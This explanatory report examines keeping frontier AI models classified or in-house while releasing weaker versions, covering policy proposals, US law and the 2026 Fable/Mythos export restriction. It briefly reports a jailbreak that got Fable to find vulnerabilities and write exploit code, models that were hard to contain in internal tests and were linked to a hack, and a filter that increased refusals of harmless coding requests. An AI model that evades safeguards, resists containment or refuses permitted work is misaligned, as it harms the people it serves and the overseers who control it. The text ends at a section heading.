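# Keeping frontier AI models classified while releasing older or distilled versions to the public

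## What it means to keep a frontier model classified

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and sell access to most of them, usually some months after they first work. Two-tier development would make that delay deliberate and lasting. The strongest model (the withheld model) would stay inside a government project, a security-cleared facility or the company that built it. Everyone else would get a weaker one (the public model), which could be an older version, a smaller one, or one from which the developer had removed dangerous abilities. Governments already keep codebreaking methods and weapon designs secret in roughly this way. Keeping an AI model secret is more unusual because its owner may want millions of people to use a closely related model every day.

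### Weights, checkpoints and access

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments and months of work on thousands of specialised chips, the model can write fluent prose and working code. Developers then train it further on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

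*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, AI Frontiers, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, but the finished weights fit on a few hard drives. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or consent, so a thief can use it without paying to train it.

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so they can recover from crashes and test the model's progress. A developer has dozens of checkpoints of varying capability at any moment, and customers get one that the developer chose and prepared for sale. A developer can therefore have a model to withhold well before its training ends, and can build a public model from an earlier checkpoint.

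One of the two main ways a company can let outsiders use a model is to serve it over an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The customer's text goes to the company's servers, which send back an answer, and the weights stay on those servers. Chat apps work the same way with an easier interface. Because every request passes through its own machines, the company can log, filter or refuse it, close the customer's account, or replace the model at short notice.

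The alternative is to release open weights, which anyone can download. The developer then loses all of those controls. Users can run the model on their own hardware and train it further, for example to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Serving the model over an API is much safer for keeping it secret, but a rival can still collect the answers and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation.

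### Classification

A government classifies information by formally marking it as restricted to authorised people. In the United States, an official with the proper authority assigns one of three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after looking into their conduct, finances and foreign ties. They must also have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires that particular information. For example, an analyst who tracks submarines would not be entitled to see a secret language model just because they hold a Top Secret clearance.

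US intelligence agencies also keep classified information on separate networks that never connect to the public internet, in data centres physically apart from commercial ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. People work with the most sensitive material in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building officially accredited as secure against eavesdropping. CoreWeave, a commercial company that rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres with SCIF accreditation, according to Constantin's *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (July 2026).

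To run a language model in this setting, engineers carry a copy of the weights across the gap and load it on servers inside, where cleared staff query it. But the developer loses the oversight an ordinary API provides unless it arranges for some inside. OpenAI did so in the contract it describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon gets the models only through a cloud service, OpenAI runs its own safeguards on them, and OpenAI engineers with clearances work alongside the government's users.

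A government that classifies an AI model may be protecting its weights, its training recipe, its test results, or the fact that it exists, and can keep one of these secret while leaving the others open. It can also withhold a testing procedure rather than a model. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House declared its voluntary framework for evaluating AI models complete but declined to disclose its contents.

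### Classified, or merely kept in-house

Formally classifying a model takes the decision to release it away from the company and gives it to the government, which decides when the secrecy ends. Researchers without clearances lose access, quite possibly including some who built the model. An employee who leaks the weights faces prosecution for mishandling national security information, in addition to any action the company takes. If a company keeps a model unreleased but it isn't classified, contracts, trade-secret law and the company's own security staff protect the weights, and its executives can release the model whenever they like.

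The level of protection differs too. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a five-step scale for the security of frontier AI developers. The lowest step, SL1, should stop hobbyists, and the highest, SL5, should withstand the world's most capable attackers, with measures comparable to those that guard nuclear weapons. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model in 2025 as aligned with SL2. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* places both companies at or just below SL3, citing a Financial Times report that was based on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify. In-house secrecy can also fail by accident, as in July 2025, when a US government staffer leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

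Acharya and Delaney argue that SL5 would be prohibitively expensive for any single firm, and that fully isolated networks could slow research and put off talented staff who are used to an open working culture. A government that classified a frontier model would face the same problems, and its restrictions would burden the people it needs to build the next one.

### One model's life, and two ways to measure its secrecy

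A hypothetical company starts training a model called Heron in month 0. In month 4, a checkpoint scores 112 on a broad test of ability, compared with 100 for the older model the company has just started selling. Staff immediately begin using Heron to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, and the company benefits from Heron while outsiders do not yet know it exists. Meanwhile, other teams test it for dangerous abilities and train it to refuse certain requests.

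In month 6 the company gives several dozen banks, power companies and government agencies vetted access to Heron, meaning they can send it requests under strict conditions but never receive the weights. In month 10 it sells access to anyone through the API. The six months between the first strong checkpoint and general sale count as secrecy, but the four months of training before that checkpoint do not, since there was nothing yet to withhold.

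ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models all go through months of internal use and testing before release, according to Acharya and Delaney. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model with gold-medal-level performance in a leading mathematics competition that it did not plan to release for months. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 to a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms in the United States and Britain, and had not released it more widely by late May, when the Times report appeared.

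Two quantities describe such a case, and people often confuse them. The delay is the number of months between a capability appearing in the withheld model and appearing in the public one, so Heron's delay is six months. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the withheld and public models on a given day. Suppose that the company's best in-house checkpoint gains two points a month, because work on Heron's successor overlaps with Heron's release, and that a new model goes on sale every six months.

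| Month | Event | Best in-house | Best on sale | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Heron checkpoint exists; older model goes on sale | 112 | 100 | 12 |
| 6 | Vetted users get Heron | 116 | 100 | 16 |
| 10, before release | Heron still withheld from the public | 124 | 100 | 24 |
| 10, after release | Heron goes on sale | 124 | 112 | 12 |

The delay is six months throughout, while the gap swings between 12 and 24 points. Just after a release the gap equals the delay multiplied by the pace of progress:

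gap = 6 months × 2 points a month = 12 points

If research speeds up to four points a month, the same six-month delay leaves a gap of 24 points on release day, and a company would have to release after three months to keep the gap at 12. A fixed delay therefore lets the gap grow whenever progress accelerates. There is some reason to expect this because, as the AI Frontiers commentary points out, a company whose withheld model speeds up its own research has a strong incentive not to sell that model to competitors.

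The delay can also differ between abilities. If the company removes Heron's hacking ability before selling it, the delay is six months for mathematics and indefinite for hacking.

Rival lag is the time a competitor needs to match the withheld model independently. Suppose a rival reaches 112 points in month 8 and starts selling its model that day. For the last two months of Heron's delay, the public can buy the same ability from the rival, and withholding the model mostly just loses the company revenue.

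### Where things stand in late 2026

Companies hold stronger models than they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, and its sources described the unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. Those models are company secrets, and companies can withhold them from the public without any law classifying them.

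The US government and AI companies have acknowledged using commercial model lines on classified networks, but they have not acknowledged any government programme that keeps a whole frontier model line classified from training onwards. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was for a time one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, which host it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes built under these contracts became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Intercept, which published the article, sued to obtain the paperwork.

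The closest case to a classified model line is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built only for US national security customers. Access is limited to people who work in classified environments, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), and a person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models can operate at the top secret level. But Anthropic describes them as specialised models that refuse less often when given classified material and are better at handling intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages. It does not claim that they are stronger overall than the Claude models on general sale, and it announced them in a press release.

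The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Until then, the models had only read such data when answering questions. A copy trained on surveillance reports could hardly be sold to the public, since its weights would have absorbed them. But only that copy would be secret, and the company would keep the commercial model it was made from.

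In May 2026, ordinary ChatGPT subscribers could use newer OpenAI models than intelligence analysts could on classified systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in classified data centres was hampering efforts by the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT there, and that the White House had approved a request for $9 billion to catch up. The NSA did have Mythos, which the public did not, but as one of Anthropic's vetted users. Mythos was Anthropic's commercial product, although the contract under negotiation was classified.

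The shortage is also modest evidence against a hidden programme in those agencies, since an organisation without the chips to run the newest commercial model on its secure networks is unlikely to have trained a better one there. It is little evidence either way about the US national laboratories, which have their own supercomputers, or about other countries. A programme whose existence was secret would also not appear in announcements.

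The US government's other dealings with unreleased models have involved testing and reporting, neither of which puts a model in government custody. The small federal centre that assesses new models has relied on companies to share details voluntarily, the Associated Press reported in November (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that started work in October, has told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

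A lasting two-tier arrangement would thus be a change from present practice, whether a company chose it or a government imposed it. Its value would depend on how long the delay could last before rivals caught up, customers left or the withheld model's own effects undid it. It would also depend on how much people could learn about the withheld model by querying the public one, which anyone may do as often as they can pay for.

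## Who proposes two tiers, and in what form

Most proposals that would lead to two-tier development would do so as a side effect of another goal, such as building very advanced AI before China does or keeping American AI companies in business, and parts of the arrangement are often vague. To compare the designs, it helps to ask who would hold the withheld model, what the public would get, how long the delay would last, and who would pay.

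### A merged national project

The best-known design is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay published after OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He predicts that AI companies will soon get close to superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than people, and that the US government will then refuse to leave the work to them. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site by 2027 or 2028. He expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the government, so the researchers would not necessarily become civil servants. He presents this mainly as a forecast, although he also thinks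 it would be better than letting a chief executive control such a weapon.

He wants data centres with no connection to outside networks and with guards on par with those of the most secure military bases. This would apply to the machines that run the finished model as well as those that train it, because a thief could take the weights from either. Ordinary customers' requests could not reach these machines, so the public would have to use a different model. He does not spell out this consequence, and the chapter contains no plan for a public model while the project is under way.

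He does discuss later releases. Once the initial danger has passed and the world has stabilised, the companies in the project would develop civilian applications privately, much as Boeing moved from bombers to the 707 airliner. Nobody could say in advance when that would be. In a footnote, he also expects developers to open-source models that lag "a couple years" behind the best, which is several times longer than the months for which companies hold models back now.

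A delay of that length fits his assumptions about China. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. If the United States were two years ahead, publishing a two-year-old model would give China little it did not already have. If the lead were only a few months, the public would be using Chinese models long before the delayed American ones came out.

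For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data-centre builders, to work out how such a project could run. They concluded that the Department of Energy should oversee a public-private partnership, because the department has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear nonproliferation. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could manage frontier AI day to day. The companies would therefore do the building, while the department supervised them and closely monitored security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

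They are much more specific than Aschenbrenner about money. They expected the big cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of federal discretionary spending by their estimate, and a national project to cost significantly more per year. They argue that Congress might pay that much after an alarming demonstration of what AI can do, but that by then it would be too late to build the project securely. They therefore propose that private investors keep funding AI improvements while the government pays for security, AI control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. When the project produced a model that it "knows can be sold securely", the profits would go to the original investors.

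This gives the public model a purpose it lacks in Aschenbrenner's version, because its sales pay for the next withheld model. It also creates disagreement over the delay, since investors would want the project to declare a model safe to sell as early as possible, while the officials in charge of security would be blamed if it did so too early. Harris and Harris want an economic "offramp" that carries capabilities from the secure site to the market, but they leave how to build one as an open question for the project's designers.

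Everyone they spoke to also agreed that a computing cluster of the necessary size would use so much power that China would know about it from the start. The government could classify the weights and the methods, but it could hardly hide that the project existed.

Both plans assume a single project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, questioned that assumption in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). They were unsure whether merging the labs would reduce racing or improve security, and they tentatively opposed a merger because it would concentrate power. The number of projects also affects which models the public can use. If one of several competing companies withholds its best model, customers can buy from another, whereas a merged project would decide alone what everyone else could use.

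### Government money for private labs

Daniel Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves law enforcement, proposed two tiers in response to a commercial problem. In an August article for Palladium magazine, he pointed to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot published K3's weights a week after Anthropic's Fable model became public again after a US government restriction. K3 did about as well as Fable on benchmarks, and one leading explanation is that Moonshot distilled American models. Research and training can make up more than half of a major lab's computing costs, and a company that serves someone else's open-weight model avoids those costs. Francis worries that American labs will lose the incentive to develop new models, and that the US military will then lose its lead.

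He proposes that the government guarantee or directly finance training runs. The government and its partners would keep the full models, and the public would get "heavily neutered" versions that support a smaller commercial business. He does not say how long the delay would be. A fixed delay would make little sense in the future he describes, because commercial models would mostly stagnate while the government's kept improving.

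Francis describes this as mostly current policy, because Fable is a reduced version of Mythos, which the public cannot use. He says the only real change is that the government would help to pay. But that understates his plan, because Anthropic still sells the public a model near the frontier, while in the future he describes, the government would finance entire training runs and use all of their output.

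Francis's plan also has a financial difficulty, because it would reduce the commercial revenue that could help pay for a frontier project, and Harris and Harris thought the government would struggle to fund one alone. Francis accepts that foreign labs would keep distilling the reduced models, so his plan would protect only what the developer had left out of them. He concedes that the plan may be unnecessary if customers keep preferring American models despite their higher price.

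### Releases on a schedule

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer also start from Chinese competition and want American labs to publish more. Their Manhattan Institute paper, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Some American labs publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but these releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers cannot plan around them. The leading labs do not open even their older models, partly for fear of distillation. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's expectation that two-year-old models would routinely become open.

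The three propose that Congress give labs the antitrust safe harbour they want, which would let competitors cooperate on security threats without being sued for collusion. In return, any lab that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The lab would keep its best weights and could go on selling access to them over an API, so the public would have to wait only for models they could run and modify themselves. The labs would bear the cost of the releases, with no government funding.

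Their requirements set both a minimum and a maximum delay. A published model must be safe enough to release and must not expose the labs' intellectual property, which are reasons to wait. It must also be better than the Chinese alternatives, which limits how long the labs can wait. They cite an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the lag is similar for other abilities, an American model released a year late would be worse than a free Chinese one. They admit that the range of workable delays is narrow.

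The labs may also have little reason to accept the trade. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former US antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. If he is right, the labs would be giving up models in exchange for permission they already have. An exemption would be worth more to them if it covered agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, where existing guidance leaves the law uncertain. The Manhattan Institute proposal would help with such agreements only if its safe harbour counted them as cooperation on safety.

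*Position* (2025) proposes a different kind of scheduled release, in which regulators would require any lab that releases a frontier model to publish a much smaller "analog" model after a specified lag. The analog would be distilled from the frontier model and trained with the same data and objectives, so outside researchers could study a close relative of the commercial model without the lab giving away the model itself. As worded, the rule would not apply to a company that kept its strongest model entirely in-house, and it might slightly encourage companies to do so.

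### Companies that keep the best model for themselves

AI companies could adopt two-tier development without a government. Mills, writing for Axios on 24 November 2026, reported a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, and among AI researchers more widely, about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some employees want to stop training new models entirely. The debate is about control. Researchers have not found a technical way to control the most advanced models reliably, and the models have been difficult to contain in internal tests.

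Outsiders could still benefit through narrower products for enterprise work, science and mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. These products might work similarly, with the company publishing or selling the model's results without letting outsiders give it instructions. The company would then delay releasing the model itself indefinitely, with funding from customers of those products, buyers of older models and investors.

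An internal-only policy addresses the risk of customers misusing a model much better than the risk of the model acting on its own. Unreleased models were behind the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, according to Mills, so withholding them from sale did not prevent it. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a company-run two-tier system. From January 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its model Agent-2 in-house and uses it to speed up its own research. By March it has a stronger model, Agent-3. In July, as rivals' models improve, OpenBrain sells the public a smaller and cheaper relative, Agent-3-mini, and keeps the full Agent-3 for itself. The public gets a weaker model of the same generation about four months later, with the timing determined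 largely by competition. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that companies will behave this way, but it shows how the public could be only months behind and still have much weaker models if research sped up enough.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One question was whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it depended on things like the company's culture or government intervention. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, though not necessarily from government agencies.

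The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 of the interviews, was that a released model would also speed up competitors' research. Another reason, given in ten, was that computing power is scarce, and chips serving customers cannot also run the company's own experiments. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case selling access would be a poor use of the chips. Another researcher described what amounts to a two-tier business, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models distilled from it.

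Money was also the main reason interviewees gave for expecting release. In ten interviews, they mentioned the companies' dependence on investors and revenue, and a startup founder said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". In seven, they raised the possibility that the government would stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

These numbers come from a small, self-selected group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal networks or other participants' recommendations. The participants gave their answers a year before the events of summer 2026. The study shows that people close to the work considered internal-only models a serious possibility well before the current debate, and identifies the pressures on each side. It is much weaker as a forecast of what companies will do.

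### Classifying the use instead of the model

A government could also leave the base model public and classify how it uses the model. An intelligence agency would run a commercial model on its secure network and keep secret the documents the model reads, the software it can operate, the instructions it follows and the tests of its performance. The public would get the base model on the same day as the agency or earlier, and commercial customers would pay most of the development cost.

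Current practice is already close to this, with Claude Gov and the Pentagon's plan to train secret copies of commercial models. This arrangement saves the government the expense of a separate frontier project and lets researchers without clearances work on the base model. But it doesn't address abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. If the base model can find and exploit flaws in a power company's software, classifying the military's use of it will not stop a criminal from using it to do the same. The case for withholding a whole model therefore depends much more on how dangerous the base model is than on how secret the government's work is.

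| Design | Who holds the withheld model | What the public gets | Delay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged national project | Government-led joint venture | Older open-weight models; civilian products later | About two years for open weights; civilian products wait for the crisis to end | Congress, with trillions of dollars |
| Energy Department partnership | Companies under federal supervision | Models that the project judges safe to sell | Until that judgment | Investors for capabilities; government for security and control |
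| Government-financed training | Government and its partners | Heavily reduced models | No set end | Increasingly the government |
| Antitrust trade | Companies, which keep the best weights | Capable open-weight models, besides access by API | Set by a release schedule | Companies, in return for legal protection |
| Mandatory analog models | Companies | Small distilled models, besides the commercial ones | A specified lag | Companies |
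| Internal-only frontier | Companies | Narrower products and older models | No set end | Customers and investors |
| Classified use | Government, for its adapted copies only | The full base model | None | Mostly commercial customers |

### How likely a government project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a forecasting exercise on the first of these routes, in which the government leads. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours and estimated who would build the first AI system that lets a team do in one week the research on AI algorithms that would take ten weeks without recent AI tools. The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model.

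On average, the participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire this system, assuming that someone in the United States first develops it by the end of 2035. Their 90% confidence intervals averaged 11% to 61%. The policy experts put the chance at 40%, compared with 28% for the forecasters.

History might suggest a figure higher than 34%. The organisers showed participants 35 past American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb, and a statistical tool that gave a 59% chance when it weighted all five categories of precedent equally. But the government had led only 23% of past AI developments. Discussion changed few minds, so the 34% is largely an average of the opinions participants brought to the meeting.

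The forecast also covers only who builds one particular system, not what the public could use. Under the organisers' definition, a contractor could keep a copy of the government's model and perhaps sell it. A private company could also build the system on its own and never release it. The probability of two-tier development could therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

The participants divided the figure among forms of government project. They gave 14% to a consortium of several labs, which is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, and 9% to a single private contractor. Francis's plan could fit either group, but only if the government controlled the start and end of training as well as paying for it. A government laboratory and a nationalised company got 4% each. If the government did lead, the participants thought a civilian agency slightly more likely to be in charge (54%) than the military or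 the intelligence agencies (46%).

Participants gave only 3% to the government legally compelling a company to build the system. They expected officials to prefer less coercive arrangements, partly out of respect for private enterprise and partly because the government would need the companies' talent.

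## The legal powers to withhold a model

To keep a company's model from the public, the US government would need legal power over something it did not build and may not have paid for. Congress has never passed a law for that purpose, so officials would have to use older laws on official secrets, nuclear weapons, patents, wartime production and exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days.

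### Secrecy, patents and wartime production

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. The information must also concern one of several listed subjects, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. A model that could hack into power companies would easily satisfy the rules on subject and damage. But if a company trained it for its own customers with investors' money, the government neither owns it nor ordered it.

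The order defines "control" as an agency's authority to regulate access to information, so officials could argue that the government controls any model whose export it can restrict. That reading would let them classify almost any regulated technology, and a company would have a strong case against it. Officials would have a much stronger legal basis for classifying a model that a contractor trains for the government, or a copy trained on secret documents. The time limit on classification would matter little, because it is normally ten years and can be 25, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then.

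The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies to information whether or not the government owns it. The act covers "restricted data", meaning information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the act to win a court order stopping The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the writer had no security clearance. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

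A language model that could explain how to design a nuclear bomb might produce restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act, and the government could probably require its developer to remove that ability. The rest of the model would fall outside the act. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) nonetheless consider the act a reasonable precedent for a new law that would classify AI research. They recall that American physicists held back a 1940 measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Secrecy helped because the Germans had made a mistake that publication would have corrected, and a government could not count on rivals making a similar mistake with AI.

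Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Several thousand orders are in force. They can cover privately funded inventions, whose owners can claim compensation. The Act comes closer than the other secrecy laws to a general power over private technology, but officials can use it only after someone applies for a patent. AI companies can keep their training methods as trade secrets, and they do not need a patent to sell access to a model.

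The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of others, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could plausibly use it to demand access to a withheld model. He could also take computing capacity that a company had set aside for customers, which would indirectly delay a public release. The Act is a weak basis for taking a model off the market, because the president cannot use it to control the general civilian distribution of a material without finding that the material is scarce and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. Chips are scarce, but the model itself is not, since a company can run as many copies as its chips allow.

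The act also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A similar order could force a company to tell officials about a secret model, but it would not give them authority over its release.

### The executive order and the memorandum of June 2026

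Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

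All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. After the 30 days, the developer may release the model whatever the government found. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from a lobbying firm, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some in the industry pushed for 14. Even the draft would have given the government a head start of a few months at most.

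The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model unusually good at designing pathogens would not meet it unless it could also hack. Outsiders also cannot see where the threshold lies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, mainly criticises officials for deciding who gets access using criteria that outsiders cannot examine. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, but the law that gives it those powers is public.

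The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers the models the government itself uses. It directs agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay, and to close the gap between the models those staff can use and the better ones available to the public. The memorandum contains no power to restrict sales, but it lets agencies develop AI internally when commercial products don't suit their security needs or missions. Such a model would belong to the government, and officials could classify it from its first checkpoint.

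The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable or substantially alter a model the military depends on without the government's approval. A company could therefore stop selling a model to the public and still have to leave it running for the military.

The executive order's 30 days of government access run up to a planned release, so a company that intends to keep a model in-house has no release date to count from. This leaves a large gap, which the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, calls the undisclosed-models loophole. Its *Under the Radar* (2026) estimates that in early 2026 the models available only to AI companies' own staff were about two months ahead of the public frontier. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model. The order mentions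 models under development, but the institute finds it unclear whether that gives officials any access to them.

The institute suggests extending the voluntary scheme to internal models, requiring companies to hand over access as soon as a model passes their previous best, or having them report regularly on what their internal models can do. The first would be the easiest to adopt and the easiest for a company to decline. A compulsory version would need a legal basis that the order lacks, though the Defense Production Act might support the reporting requirement, as it did under Biden. All three would let officials see the withheld model sooner, but the public would remain just as far behind.

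### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

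On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

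The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak had exposed and how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the government gave no details in its first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

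Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company later tested other models and reported that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others who saw the research broadly agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings and saw no risk that other public models didn't also pose (Associated Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Los Angeles Times). A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings told Fortune that the research was not meant for offensive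 purposes (Ma, 2026).

The evidence about this particular jailbreak therefore favors Anthropic. The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss, because Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards within days, and Anthropic thinks people will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But that argument also applies to other companies' models, and Anthropic said the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

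Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. His letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline until he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

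OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol without a formal order requiring it to. On 26 June it released the model to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI wrote that it did this at the government's request and did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, then evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The company launched the model more widely in July. Quartz (2026) pointed out that a customer list chosen by the government went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

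### Whether the export order was lawful

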